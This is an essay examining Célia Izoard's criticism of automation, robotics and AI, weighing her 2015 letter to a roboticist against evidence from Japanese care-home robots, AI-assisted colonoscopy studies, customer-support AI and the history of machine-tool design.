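# Célia Izoard's arguments against automation, robotics and AI

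## Who Izoard is and how she came to criticise technology

Célia Izoard is a French journalist, translator and essayist who studied philosophy and has written about the social and ecological costs of new technologies since the 2000s. She contributes to Revue Z, a magazine of investigation and social criticism, and to Reporterre, an online environmental newspaper. Agone published her translation of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 2021. She mainly argues that automation takes skill and autonomy from workers, strengthens large firms and depends on destructive industry. She holds the engineers who design automated systems partly responsible.

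Automation means transferring tasks and decisions from people to a machine or program. The term covers both welding robots and the diagnostic computers in garages, and doesn't imply that the transfer is good or harmful. Izoard thinks it mostly does harm. In her view, people lose skills and also control over their work, their tools and their daily lives, a wider loss called dispossession.

Her work belongs to technocritique, a French current of thought that treats technologies as political choices people can refuse. The historian François Jarrige, who has written the current's history, applies this approach to AI in *Le travail au temps de l'IA* (2025). He argues that AI splits jobs into small tasks even further than before, that nobody has to accept this as fate, and that workers need new forms of resistance. The activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, also part of the current, goes further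 and holds in *Rendez-nous notre objet d'aliénation favori !* that technology itself is the problem, whatever its applications. Izoard, by contrast, approves of some tools. In *Extraire des métaux pour sauver la planète ?*, a 2024 interview with the left-wing review Contretemps, she praised carpenters' collectives and workshops that spin local wool, and she called for freeing technique from its dependence on mining.

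### Books, translations and collectives

Izoard wrote her early work with others, through two groups. L'Échappée is a publishing house that the libertarian activists Cédric Biagini and Guillaume Carnino founded in 2005. The Marcuse group is a collective that signs its books jointly. Its name honours the philosopher Herbert Marcuse and abbreviates a French phrase about critical thinking for "survivors of the economy".

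Izoard also contributed as a translator, and much of this work concerned the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s to defend their trades. She translated the American writer Kirkpatrick Sale's history of the revolt into French, and L'Échappée reissued it in January 2023 as *La révolte luddite*, with her name beside Sale's. For Biagini, Carnino and colleagues' *Les luddistes en France*, a collective volume on machine-breaking, she translated a chapter by the historian Michelle Perrot on French workers and machines in the early nineteenth century.

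Her main texts, with her part in each, are these:

- *La Tyrannie technologique* (2007). Izoard contributed to this L'Échappée collection, which Biagini and Carnino led. The contributors argue that digital devices reorganise social life as a system, however useful each one may be.
- *La Liberté dans le coma* (2012). Izoard was one of several writers in the Marcuse group who produced this essay against electronic identification, such as chip cards and biometric checks. They argue that people who depend on large bureaucracies and industries for everything will find it hard to refuse the surveillance that comes with them.
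- Open letter to the roboticist Philippe Souères (September 2015). Izoard argues that a researcher who automates other people's work bears responsibility for what becomes of them.
- *La Machine est ton seigneur et ton maître* (2015). Izoard edited these accounts by Chinese workers at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and wrote the closing essay, which ties Silicon Valley to their factories.
- *Merci de changer de métier* (2020). Izoard (2020), in *Merci de changer de métier*, addresses open letters to researchers, engineers and start-up founders who work on driverless cars, companion robots and automated factories, and urges them to change jobs. Olivier Lefebvre, an employee of a driverless-car start-up, ends the book with his own account of how he came to resign.
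- *La Ruée minière au XXIe siècle* (2024). Izoard argues that digging up far more metal in the name of the climate will worsen the ecological crisis, and that rich countries should use less metal. Mainieri (2025), in *Mines to the rescue of the planet?*, notes that she visited mines in Spain and Morocco for it.

The mining book was still her latest when the engineering school Centrale Nantes (2025) invited her to speak in March 2025. The Breton news site Splann ! introduced her as the book's author when it announced a talk on extractivism in May 2026. Extractivism is an economy built on taking ever more raw material from the ground, at the expense of those who live there.

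Over the years her subject moved from the effects of machines on their users to the places where other people make them. She took up AI late and only in part. The 2015 letter is about robots, but in the 2024 interview she named AI directly, and described screens and AI as the area where people most revere technology and most readily forget its physical basis.

### The setting of the 2015 letter

The letter to Souères grew out of an issue of Revue Z on "innovation" and its social effects in San Francisco, Bangalore and Toulouse. In Toulouse the magazine's team met researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a public robotics and automation laboratory. Izoard went there because of Romeo 2, a publicly funded project to develop robots that would keep old people company and help teach children. The laboratory worked on it with Aldebaran Robotics, a private company that the Japanese group SoftBank took over in early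 2015.

Izoard interviewed Souères and told him beforehand that she would respond later in writing. She explained in the letter that this let her listen without interrupting to object. Revue Z published her reply on its blog at the news site Mediapart on 26 September 2015. Two weeks later a reader copied the whole text to the free-software site LinuxFr, where dzecniv (2015), in *Lettre ouverte à Philippe Souères, roboticien (revue Z)*, recommended it to fellow "geeks". He thought the magazine's team were critical without being outright neo-Luddites, and that people who enjoy new technology ought to face such questions more often.

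Souères's views appear in the letter only in a few sentences that Izoard quotes, and she chose which of them to answer. She did so openly and ended by asking him to write back. The letter is therefore good evidence of what she thinks but weaker evidence of what roboticists think. Souères stayed in the field. LAAS-CNRS lists papers of his from 2021 on the design and movement of legged robots, and the CNRS page *Philippe Souères* lists him as the CNRS's director for PEPR Robotique, a national robotics research programme.

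### Technology in the place of politics

Izoard told Contretemps that her interest began with a feeling that history had stopped. As a teenager she read novels about the Resistance, and her family had lived through the persecution of the Jews under the Occupation and later the events of May 1968. Around 2000 she saw nothing comparable. Periods seemed to differ only in their devices: the Walkman and the Macintosh, then the pager and the CD, then the mobile phone and the mp3.

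Hannah Arendt and Guy Debord helped her to explain this. Arendt had distinguished political action, in which people begin something new together, from the labour that keeps them alive and the manufacture that supplies them with things. Debord had argued in *La Société du spectacle* (1967) that capitalism turns people into spectators of their own lives, who consume images and goods instead of acting. Izoard concluded that technology "had swallowed up politics" and that people had become extras in a history of industrial production. Francis Fukuyama had claimed that history ended with the victory of liberal capitalism. Izoard thought it had ended only because consumer goods held everyone's attention, while people in rich countries hardly noticed the coups, debt crises, famines and revolts in much of the world.

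The nuclear industry was another early influence. Before she took up computing, she learned with disbelief that one accident could make a region uninhabitable for centuries, that this had already happened, and that governments had continued with nuclear power. Svetlana Alexievich's book of testimonies from Chernobyl persuaded her that industrial societies, fascinated by their own power, deny how helpless they are to deal with its consequences. She looks for the same denial elsewhere in most of her later work.

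Surveillance cameras, giant advertising screens and mobile phones then filled the streets, and she was astonished that nobody wanted such a society yet nobody did anything to stop it. Her claim that nobody wanted it is hard to accept as it stands, since millions of people bought mobile phones because they wanted them. It is more defensible to say that people choose devices one at a time and never get to decide on the society those devices create together. Izoard came close to saying this in the 2015 letter, where she wrote that technologies shape daily life far more than elections do, and that politicians of every party share the same enthusiasm for them.

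Even so, "swallowed up" is too strong. French politicians have sometimes treated technologies as matters for public decision. Parliament passed a data protection law in 1978 after an outcry over a plan to link government files, and the government suspended the growing of genetically modified maize in 2008. Izoard herself now seems to think that politics can recover what it has lost. In 2024 she said that anticapitalist movements had been badly hurt by abandoning representative democracy, and she proposed local assemblies to plan the use of resources, especially minerals.

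### Why judging machines became taboo

Izoard argues that passing judgement on machines had become taboo, which is why few people objected to the new ones even though few wanted them. With the Marcuse group and L'Échappée, she set out to find out where the taboo came from. In the interview she briefly gave three historical causes as examples: the repression of the Luddites, the nineteenth-century faith in progress, and the legacy of Stalinism on the left.

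In *The Achievements of 'General Ludd'*, Sale (1999) dates the start of the Luddite revolt to the night of 4 November 1811, when armed men marched on the home of a master weaver named Hollingsworth near Nottingham. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing Sale's book, puts the main period of activity at fifteen months and the damage at about £100,000. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January. Izoard sees this repression as the moment when industrial machines and bourgeois property became untouchable.

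The violence is beyond dispute, but a historian would question the turning point. An act of 1788 already punished frame-breaking with transportation, so the law had begun to protect machines a generation earlier. Nor did the hangings end the practice, since workers in the United States were smashing machinery in the 1820s and 1830s. The Kirkus reviewer doubts that the Luddites deserve so much attention. The reasoning also has a gap, because a law that protects a machine as property need not stop anyone from thinking the machine harmful. The revolt does support Izoard on a different point. She wants people to judge particular machines by their effects again, as the Luddites did. They objected to machinery "hurtful" to the community, and the men at Hollingsworth's house attacked his newly installed frames but left the district's steam-powered mills alone.

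The second cause she gives for the stigma on critics of technology, which she calls the religion of Progress, has better support. A reviewer for La Vie des idées (2010) cites historians who found that both liberals and radicals in England glorified machinery, and that there was a cult of the heroic inventor from the 1820s. Jarrige's longer history also supports her. According to *À vos ordres Général Ludd ?*, a review of it in Contretemps, he dates the "invention of industrialism" to 1800–1850 and describes how people gradually came to see technology as separate from social life. Technology seen that way is difficult to argue about politically. But the word "religion" suggests more agreement than there was. The essay *Utopies, dystopies et contre utopies autour de l'homme et la machine* describes liberals, socialists, conservatives and reactionaries as fighting over what industrial change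 meant.

Of the three claims, the one about Stalinism fits the chronology least well. Izoard says that Stalinism terrorised critics of large-scale industry by casting suspicion on them as reactionaries, and that left-wing circles inherited the habit. But the left was defending machinery long before Stalin. English radicals praised it in the 1820s. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* (1867) that workers needed time to learn to attack capital's use of machines instead of the machines themselves, and Lenin recommended American methods of factory management in 1918. Another article in Contretemps, on Jarrige's research, traces the picture of the Luddites as reactionaries or fools to both liberal and Marxist clichés. Stalinist parties may well have made an old attitude more dangerous to challenge, but Izoard gives no evidence in the interview of how those parties treated particular critics, which she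 would need to show this.

The stigma itself is easier to document. Pièces et main d'œuvre complain that left-leaning admirers of Silicon Valley accused them of technophobia, obscurantism and even "Pétainism", after the head of the wartime Vichy regime. They have a stake in the dispute, but their complaint fits Izoard's description. It is less clear that the stigma amounts to a taboo. Jarrige thinks the environmental and health disasters of recent decades have made new room for radical criticism of technology, and Izoard's own books have come out with publishers as large as Seuil. Such criticism is published freely enough, but it has had much less influence on which machines laboratories and companies decide to build.

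### The case for automation

The opposing view is that automation raises living standards and relieves people of heavy, dangerous or dull work, and that its harms come from how it is used and regulated. Machines increase what each hour of labour produces, which makes goods cheaper and lets societies afford higher pay, shorter hours, and better schools and hospitals. People who hold this view can accept that some workers lose their trades, as the Luddites did, but favour retraining, unemployment insurance, labour law and pollution rules over a ban, which would deprive everyone else of the benefits. Izoard's case depends on the claim that the harm comes from the machines themselves, because of how engineers design them and the materials they require. If better laws and fairer employers could remove the harm and keep the machines, her criticism would apply to governments and companies, and engineers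 would bear much less of the blame.

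## What automation does to workers' skill and autonomy

Izoard explains how she thinks the machines themselves harm workers in only a few lines of the 2015 letter that dzecniv reposted. She says automation "captures" technical know-how, often that of a craft. Engineers turn it into a routine and build the routine into a system, and the worker, now an "operator", only has to follow it. Sociologists call it deskilling when a machine or procedure takes over the skill, judgement or discretion in a job.

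In *Le futur du travail*, the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell (2022) gives an example of such capture from a car factory's paint shop, where a robot records the position of a painter's tool every twenty milliseconds and can then repeat the whole sequence without the painter. He also describes the machine tools that General Electric brought into its factories after the Second World War. Until then, skilled machinists, many of them union members, had set their own pace of production. The new tools followed a coded description of each part, so managers no longer depended on the machinists' skill. General Electric wanted to take control from the machinists as much as it wanted to save on wages.

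Izoard also argues that people put up with this because they expect machines to do away with work altogether, so each demotion looks temporary, although another always follows. Carbonell's book supports her view that the promise of an end to work is false. Two Oxford economists estimated in 2013 that automation threatened about 47% of American jobs, yet work has persisted. Tesla planned to assemble cars in California almost without people, but its head, Elon Musk, admitted that the company had automated too much, and about 10,000 people worked at the plant in 2018. It is less clear that workers accept demotion because they believe the promise, since many may have no say in which machines their employer buys.

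### Car repair

Izoard's first detailed example is the car. Modern cars contain small computers that control the engine and brakes and store a code when a sensor registers a fault. Mechanics read these codes with a diagnostic case (*valise*), which engineers design for each model. Izoard directly blames the electronics for the fact that most people can no longer hope to repair their own cars, and so lose money as well as independence. She writes that even the local mechanic loses mechanical know-how because of the case, and with it some creativity and freedom every working day.

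The argument is stronger for owners than for mechanics. An owner with ordinary tools could clean a carburettor but can't correct the software of a fuel-injection system. Mechanics still need skill, some of it new, because a fault code often identifies only the circuit where a reading went wrong, and they have to find out whether the sensor, the wiring or the engine is faulty. Izoard also leaves out what drivers gained, such as anti-lock brakes and cleaner engines.

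Part of the loss comes from the rules on who may see the manufacturer's data. A 2007 European regulation requires carmakers to give independent garages access to repair information. Such laws can return some control to mechanics without removing any electronics from the car. They do little for owners who used to repair their cars with a set of spanners, because that loss follows more directly from the car's design.

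### Home care and machines as company

Her second example is a prediction about home carers. Romeo 2, the robot project that took her to Toulouse, was part of a wider effort to bring robots into personal care, and she asked Souères to imagine these carers' daily life after the first machines arrived. In 2015 they often earned the French minimum wage, a little over nine euros an hour before deductions. Agencies paid them for short visits but not for the cost of travelling between them, and their hours changed constantly. Most were women with little schooling who worked alone, and many were recent immigrants with a temporary permit or no papers, so they were in no position to bargain.

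Izoard expected a "companion" with cameras, sensors and a screen to make carers' work worse. The carer would spend her time on faults, updates and downloads, and on helping the old person use the device. It would monitor her as well as the client, and its prompts would standardise what she did. Agencies could then shorten visits and sell electronic monitoring as an extra. Once clients expected monitoring, small providers that couldn't afford the equipment would leave the market.

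She also doubted that machines make good company. The old people she knew cursed the remote controls, telephones and alarms that relatives too busy to look after them had given them. Some still struggled to master the devices to seem up to date. She thought they most wanted the company of family, children and animals, but retirement homes refused animals. A French law of April 2024 has since given residents a conditional right to bring their pets, which makes her preferred alternative more realistic. However, her evidence is a handful of personal observations, and she says her main objection to these robots is what it takes to manufacture them.

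### The argument that robots improve work

The Académie des technologies, a French body that advises on technology, takes the opposite view in its report *Les robots dans l'industrie*. Garnier, Gomez and colleagues write that every major development that led to modern civilisation came from the search for efficiency. In their account, the printing press, the Jacquard loom and the steam engine let societies meet their basic needs with less labour, which freed people for science, the arts, services and thought. They expect robots to continue this pattern by relieving workers of the hardest jobs so that they can move on to more rewarding tasks. They write that operators often fear a robot's arrival but later feel satisfied and even proud, because they find that the factory still needs people and that they can "tame the beast".

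They offer no survey of operators to support this, and several contributors worked for Altran, an engineering consultancy. They concede more to Izoard than their tone suggests. They blame Frederick Taylor's method of splitting jobs into simple tasks for alienating workers and making those tasks easy to mechanise. They list lower labour costs as the first source of a robot's profitability, and accept that workers will resent robots if those who lose their jobs can't find others that pay as well. They therefore disagree with Izoard mainly about what usually happens to the workers who keep their jobs.

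### What happened in Japanese nursing homes

The best test of Izoard's prediction comes from Japan, although the studies cover nursing homes and she was writing about home care. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2026), Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues analysed a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. The survey defined a robot as any machine that senses, decides and acts, so most were monitors that detect when a resident gets out of bed or falls. Others helped staff lift people.

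Homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in ways that also affect staffing, so the economists based their estimates on the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise, which seemed unrelated to its shortage of carers. They estimated that robots increased the number of care workers by about 28% and of nurses by about 39%, and made managers less likely to report trouble keeping staff. In a simple comparison, homes with robots had only 3% to 8% more staff than homes without them, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

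These results count against the fear that robots will leave care homes without human staff, but they fit Izoard's description of insecure work. All of the increase came from "non-regular" employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about twelve per home. The survey didn't record hours, so it doesn't show whether residents received more care. Some homes may have replaced one full-time carer with two part-time ones.

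In a later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 and found that carers put more effort into "human touch" work as robots took over a larger share of some tasks. Homes with more robots also restrained residents less often and reported fewer pressure sores. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists add that staff left less often, but that residents fell more in homes with mobility robots, which help them move about. This second study shows only correlations, since better-run homes may both buy robots and treat people well.

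The anthropologist James Wright saw something closer to Izoard's prediction. He spent seven months in a Japanese care home with 37 care staff and 80 residents while it tried out three robots: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a mechanical seal; and Pepper, a humanoid designed by Aldebaran, the company behind Romeo 2. The robots gave carers more tasks, made parts of their work less skilled and raised the home's costs. Wright told the anthropologist Jason Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that staff had to clean, store, update and move the machines, which displaced the skilled work of talking with residents and getting to know them. Managers at several other homes told him that people had largely stopped using their robots within a few months.

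Wright also found that a machine can relieve a real burden and still be unwelcome. More than 80% of the carers had back pain, yet they rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other robots. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one objected to moving a person "like a piece of luggage". But when Eggleston and colleagues questioned more than 700 managers in 2020, over 85% agreed that lifting devices reduced workers' physical burden. Both groups may be right, since the managers were answering a question about physical strain, which was not the carers' only concern. The same carers were happy to use tablets for their notes and robot vacuum cleaners for the floors. Izoard's objection fits Hug well but not the vacuum cleaners, which took away a chore nobody wanted.

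Her prediction about extra technical work has held up best. Wright's account supports it, and so does the research that Eggleston and colleagues review, which found that robots needed maintenance, had technical problems and required staff to mediate between them and residents. The evidence is mixed on her fear that carers would lose time with people. In a Japanese government survey, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often, but the figure doesn't show whether the lost visits were pointless night-time checks or welcome moments of company.

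There is less evidence on surveillance and on whether small providers survive. The Japanese surveys record robots that watch residents, but not whether managers use them to watch staff. Larger homes adopted robots more often, as Izoard would expect, but prefectures typically paid half the price of each machine, up to about $1,000, and neither study reports small homes closing because of robots. Wright suspects that robots could make it easier for immigrant carers to work in Japanese care homes, while making the work cheaper and less secure. Eggleston and colleagues found that homes with robots hired more immigrants, but the robots didn't appear to be the cause.

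The evidence on robots as companions is even more limited. The reviewed research suggests that robots can improve old people's mood and reduce loneliness. It also finds that nursing staff are more willing to accept robots for heavy or indirect tasks than for feeding, bathing and emotional support.

### What care robots can do in 2026

Souères told Izoard that talk of humanoids picking up old people after a fall was a kind of bluff, since roboticists were struggling to build one that could walk without falling over. She replied that nobody needed a humanoid to start automating care, because companies were already selling mobile screens that could speak a few sentences. She was largely right, since bed monitors and lifting aids spread in Japanese homes without any need for a walking robot.

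His remark is now out of date. Humanoids ran a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, although several fell and most failed to finish. Chinese companies are bringing cheaper, mass-produced care machines and new humanoids to the market, according to Asia Times. Care robots in 2026 can watch for accidents with AI, support people with dementia and help organise staff work, and specialised machines lift, bathe and feed people. But running a race is much easier to make safe than lifting a frail person out of bed. Eggleston and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that recent advances had only brought care robots closer to being reliable and affordable enough for wide use outside Japan.

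### Skilled judgement with AI and without it

The nursing-home studies provide little evidence on whether individual workers lose abilities, but a study of colonoscopies tests this more directly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews the study, in which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. The doctors still performed some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

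This looks like the loss Izoard describes, and it occurred in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the season or the mix of patients could explain the drop. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it needed confirmation.

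Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial that did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure includes polyps other than adenomas but excludes smaller ones, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

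| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the system. After they lost access to it, they did no better or worse than before they had it, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. The trial had only 13 doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so it can't rule out a small loss of skill. All 13 had also learned the procedure before they were given AI in the trial. People who learn with AI from the start might come to depend on it more, though the one small study on this suggests otherwise. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach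 and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI got better results in later examinations.

Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. So even if the Polish result is correct, a patient may be better off with a somewhat deskilled doctor and a working machine. The danger comes when the machine is missing or wrong. Izoard's idea of autonomy helps explain this danger, because a doctor who can no longer manage alone is less able to refuse the system or notice its mistakes.

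The clearest case of AI helping beginners comes from office work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best and most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement when it went offline, which suggests they had learned from it.

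Izoard's account of capture describes this system well. Its makers trained it on past conversations so that it could pass on the best agents' habits to everyone else. But other workers learned from the captured know-how, whereas she expected it only to turn them into followers. Her argument is stronger for the experts, who supplied the examples and whose particular skill the company now needs less. Whether automation deskills people therefore depends partly on whose skill one measures. A rise in output per hour also doesn't measure how free agents are to ignore a suggestion.

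### Worse work instead of no work

Carbonell makes a related criticism. He thinks that new technologies usually change, intensify and monitor work, and that the debate about disappearing jobs misses this. Companies usually automate only some of a job's tasks, and other people have to build, feed and maintain the machines. He applies this argument to AI in *Un taylorisme augmenté* (2025). Jarrige, who reviewed the book, summarises its thesis as "augmented Taylorism", meaning that AI used by companies simplifies, standardises and splits up even highly qualified jobs.

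Translators are one of Carbonell's main examples. Many now correct a machine's draft, which is duller and less secure than writing their own, and he calls what they lose "machinic dispossession". The phrase is close to Izoard's, but he concentrates on employers' control over work, while she also counts the car owner and the old person at home among the dispossessed. He wants workers to organise and win democratic control over production and innovation, whereas Izoard asks researchers to stop building some of the machines. The customer-support results are hard to reconcile with his thesis, since beginners there gained competence. But the academy's thesis doesn't easily fit the translators, who lost the interesting part of their work to the machine and were left with the tedious part.

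Izoard's argument now extends to programmers, whom her letter doesn't discuss. She told Souères that his work took away from other people the freedom to tinker that he enjoyed. Programmers long had that freedom too, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Programmers there may have lost less than the translators, because engineers who decide what to build and reject bad code still exercise a good deal of judgement, at least as long as they can tell good code from bad without having written much of it.

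## Whether technology is neutral and what engineers are responsible for

Izoard blames engineers as well as employers for these losses. Philippe Souères told her in an interview in Toulouse that he didn't feel responsible for the applications of his research. "The scientist is an artist," he said, according to the letter that dzecniv reposted. She took him to mean that morality, politics and religion should stay out of the work. In his view, a scientist's real problem is whatever holds him back, and professional ethics means carrying on until he has a convincing result. To him, limits on research felt "as if someone wanted to stop me drawing". He said he cared only about perfecting robots that imitate the richness of human and animal movement.

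The argument for this is reasonable, since researchers often can't foresee how others will use their findings. The same study of balance may help people who make artificial legs, warehouse robots or weapons. A government that paid only for work with approved uses would lose much of what scientists discover by accident.

### The artist's freedom and the roboticist's

Izoard begins by doubting that artists have the freedom Souères imagines. She asks whether anyone can separate the beauty of Billie Holiday's or Nina Simone's music from their anger at the humiliation of Black Americans, and how a pro-slavery school of music would have been remembered. Artists who ignore their work's place in the world, she suggests, produce the kind of work that decorates office blocks and motorway junctions. She is right that people judge art morally, but few would stop an artist they disapprove of from working,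 and Souères was mainly asking for the same tolerance.

A drawing also imposes very little on people who dislike it, whereas drivers and mechanics have to live with the car electronics that researchers at Souères's laboratory helped to design. The anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wrote that other people's freedom extended his own to infinity. Izoard uses this line against Souères, arguing that a roboticist's freedom doesn't extend other people's, because he often transfers their technical decisions to a machine.

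A technology can affect people without taking away their freedom, though. A new bus route or a cheaper loom changes the lives of people who never agreed to it, and nobody could do much if every such change needed everyone's permission. Izoard's argument also needs the premise that people should have a say over technologies that reorganise their work. This is a fair demand to make of a public laboratory, but it justifies public control of research programmes and doesn't show that Souères himself has to stop.

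Izoard believes him when he says he cares only about movement, but points out that he works at the forefront of one of the decade's largest industrial programmes. Besides Romeo 2, he worked on robots for the European Commission's "factory of the future" programme. By her account, it had a budget of €1.15 billion for 2014–2020 and funded research only when public laboratories joined with companies. This is her best reply to him, because he can't claim that the applications were unforeseeable when the sponsors had named them before the work began.

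Izoard thinks researchers miss this because they see themselves as disinterested scholars in an ivory tower. Funders decide where a programme starts and what it is for, while the researcher has a freedom that she compares to a right to walk around the yard of a very narrow discipline. She suspects that Souères dismissed care robots because taking them seriously would have damaged his image of himself. The reason he gave her was simpler. He thought the talk of humanoid carers was a bluff. He seems to have been right about Romeo. *Aldebaran, maker of Pepper and Nao robots, put in receivership* (Demaitre, 2025) reports that Aldebaran intended Romeo as a research platform towards household robots, and that it was less popular than the company's other models. But his scepticism creates a different problem for him, because his laboratory was accepting public money for a purpose he apparently didn't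 believe in.

### Public research and private firms

Izoard's argument about power starts with that money. She writes that the public had put tens of millions of euros into this work and that Aldebaran would take all the profits. She gives no source for the figure. She adds that the state was creating artificial demand for robots by equipping schools and hospitals with them, as it had done for home computing in the 1980s by giving away terminals for Minitel, a French forerunner of the web.

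One of Souères's colleagues told her that Aldebaran could have got just as far without the partnership, because the laboratory publishes all its results. She replied that by the 1950s Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, was already criticising the cynicism of leaving research results open for anyone to exploit. Only large firms have a reason to use such results and the means to understand, develop and sell them. In her view, the colleague had therefore conceded that the laboratory would work for private firms even without a contract.

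She applies the same reasoning to public data in Toulouse. Bertrand Serp, who ran digital policy for the city's metropolitan authority, was also president of an association that campaigned for open data, including data from electronic transport passes. Izoard says this data is useless to most residents but very valuable to Google, which was collecting it for its maps and transit services. She concludes that the association was knowingly campaigning to give Google free access to passengers' data.

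The imbalance is real, but secrecy would make it worse. If the laboratory gave its results only to Aldebaran, the company would have an advantage that it doesn't get when the results are published. Smaller users also benefit from open work. LAAS-CNRS helped to develop Pinocchio, a free software library for calculating how robots move, and universities elsewhere use it. Residents who never look at a transport dataset may still use a journey planner that depends on it. Licences can also help, as with OpenStreetMap, whose volunteers require anyone who publishes an improved version of their database to share it on the same terms. But no licence gives a neighbourhood association Google's staff and computers, so Izoard is right that formal equality of access doesn't make users equally powerful.

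### What became of Aldebaran

Izoard's forecast of private profit proved wrong. SoftBank bought Aldebaran for $100 million in 2012, earlier than her letter suggests, and bought out the founder in 2015. Demaitre reports that the company sold about 20,000 small Nao robots and 17,000 Peppers, but that only 15% of firms renting a Pepper planned to renew their contracts. A German company, United Robotics Group, took over in 2022 and stopped funding Aldebaran in 2024, after a year in which the robot maker made an operating loss of about $29 million.

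A court liquidated Aldebaran on 2 June 2025, and 106 people lost their jobs. The Chinese company Maxvision paid €900,000 at auction for the equipment and materials, according to Eurofound's *Aldebaran, Bankruptcy in France* (2025). The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025) says Maxvision also acquired the intellectual property behind the two robots. Maxvision plans to make them in China and use the technology in fields including elderly care, education and border security, according to heise's *Pepper and Nao rescued*. Its new French company, Maxtronics, is continuing the Nao line and wants robots to work in homes for older people, among other places.

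So the private owners didn't make the fortune Izoard expected. Her complaint about who ends up with publicly funded knowledge holds up better, since another private company now owns Aldebaran's technology. Two deputies from the left-wing party La France insoumise made similar complaints in March 2025. Sophia Chikirou, in *Redressement judiciaire de la société AIdebaran Robotics*, wrote that the foundation behind the German owner had received substantial public funding, including the research tax credit, before it withdrew. Hadrien Clouet, in *Liquidation de l'entreprise Aldebaran*, reported the staff representatives' view that the foundation had used Aldebaran as a research cost centre and kept it from selling its own robots. If the representatives are right, Aldebaran's accounts understate what its work earned for the wider group. But both deputies were pressing the government to intervene,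 and neither cited accounts to support these claims.

### Design, institutions and production

Souères's defence relies on the neutrality thesis, the view that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and only its uses can be judged. The French academic Guillaume Carbou (2025), in *En finir avec la neutralité de l'IA*, gives the usual example of a knife, which can cut a potato or threaten a passer-by. The thesis has had many defenders on the left. Framatophe (2025), in *Techno parade*, quotes the essayist Jacques Julliard, who held that capitalism's misuse of technical progress is no reason to condemn the progress itself. President François Mitterrand made a similar case in 1981 for computing, which he thought could bring unemployment and oppression if France handled it badly, or jobs and decentralised power if France introduced it intelligently.

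Izoard, like Jarrige, rejects the idea that technology is neutral. La Vie des idées (2016) quotes Jarrige as saying that the real divide is between people who call technologies neutral tools and people who see them as instruments of power, not between those for and against technology. But "technology is not neutral" can mean that a design gives control to some people and takes it from others, that institutions decide who benefits from a machine, or that making a machine does harm however people use it. Izoard argues all three in the letter without separating them, though each implies that different people are to blame.

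The clearest evidence on design comes from the American historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* (1984) is the basis for Carbonell's account of General Electric's machine tools. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* describes another way to automate them, called record-playback, which the company invented in 1946–47. A machine recorded a machinist's movements and then repeated them. General Electric instead adopted numerical control, a coded system that let a programmer prepare the work away from the shop floor. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the US Air Force worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959. The military spent $62 million on development alone, and the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. Noble concludes that industry rejected equally promising methods because they left skilled workers in control of production.

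This history supports Izoard against the claim that engineers simply find the most efficient design, but it complicates her idea that automation "captures" know-how. Record-playback captured a machinist's skill directly, using much the same technique as the paint-shop robot that Carbonell describes as confiscating a painter's work. Yet Noble regards record-playback as the better option for workers, because the company still needed a machinist to make each recording. Whether capturing know-how dispossesses workers therefore depends partly on who makes the recordings and who may change them.

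Noble's critics doubted that numerical control itself did so much harm. In an exchange with the journalist James Fallows in *The New York Review of Books*, Kuttner, who ran a tool company in Michigan, accepted that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting metal. But he estimated that those firms had under 10% of the installed machines, and said most of the machines belonged to small workshops, where he thought the technology could raise skill. Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, admired its history but was much less persuaded by its suggestion that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. Kuttner had a commercial interest in the machines, but his point is a good one. If the same kind of machine can deskill workers in one firm and teach them programming in another, managers bear much of the responsibility for the result.

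Carbou thinks that some technologies need particular institutions, which can't simply be added afterwards. A country that chooses nuclear power also needs central control of a large grid, guarded sites and accident plans. He argues that AI requires a lot of capital in few hands and the central processing of personal data. This description fits today's largest models, but it fits less well the models that companies publish for others to download and run, although training those also takes large sums. Lawmakers can alter such arrangements without changing a machine's design, as they did when they gave independent garages access to repair data.

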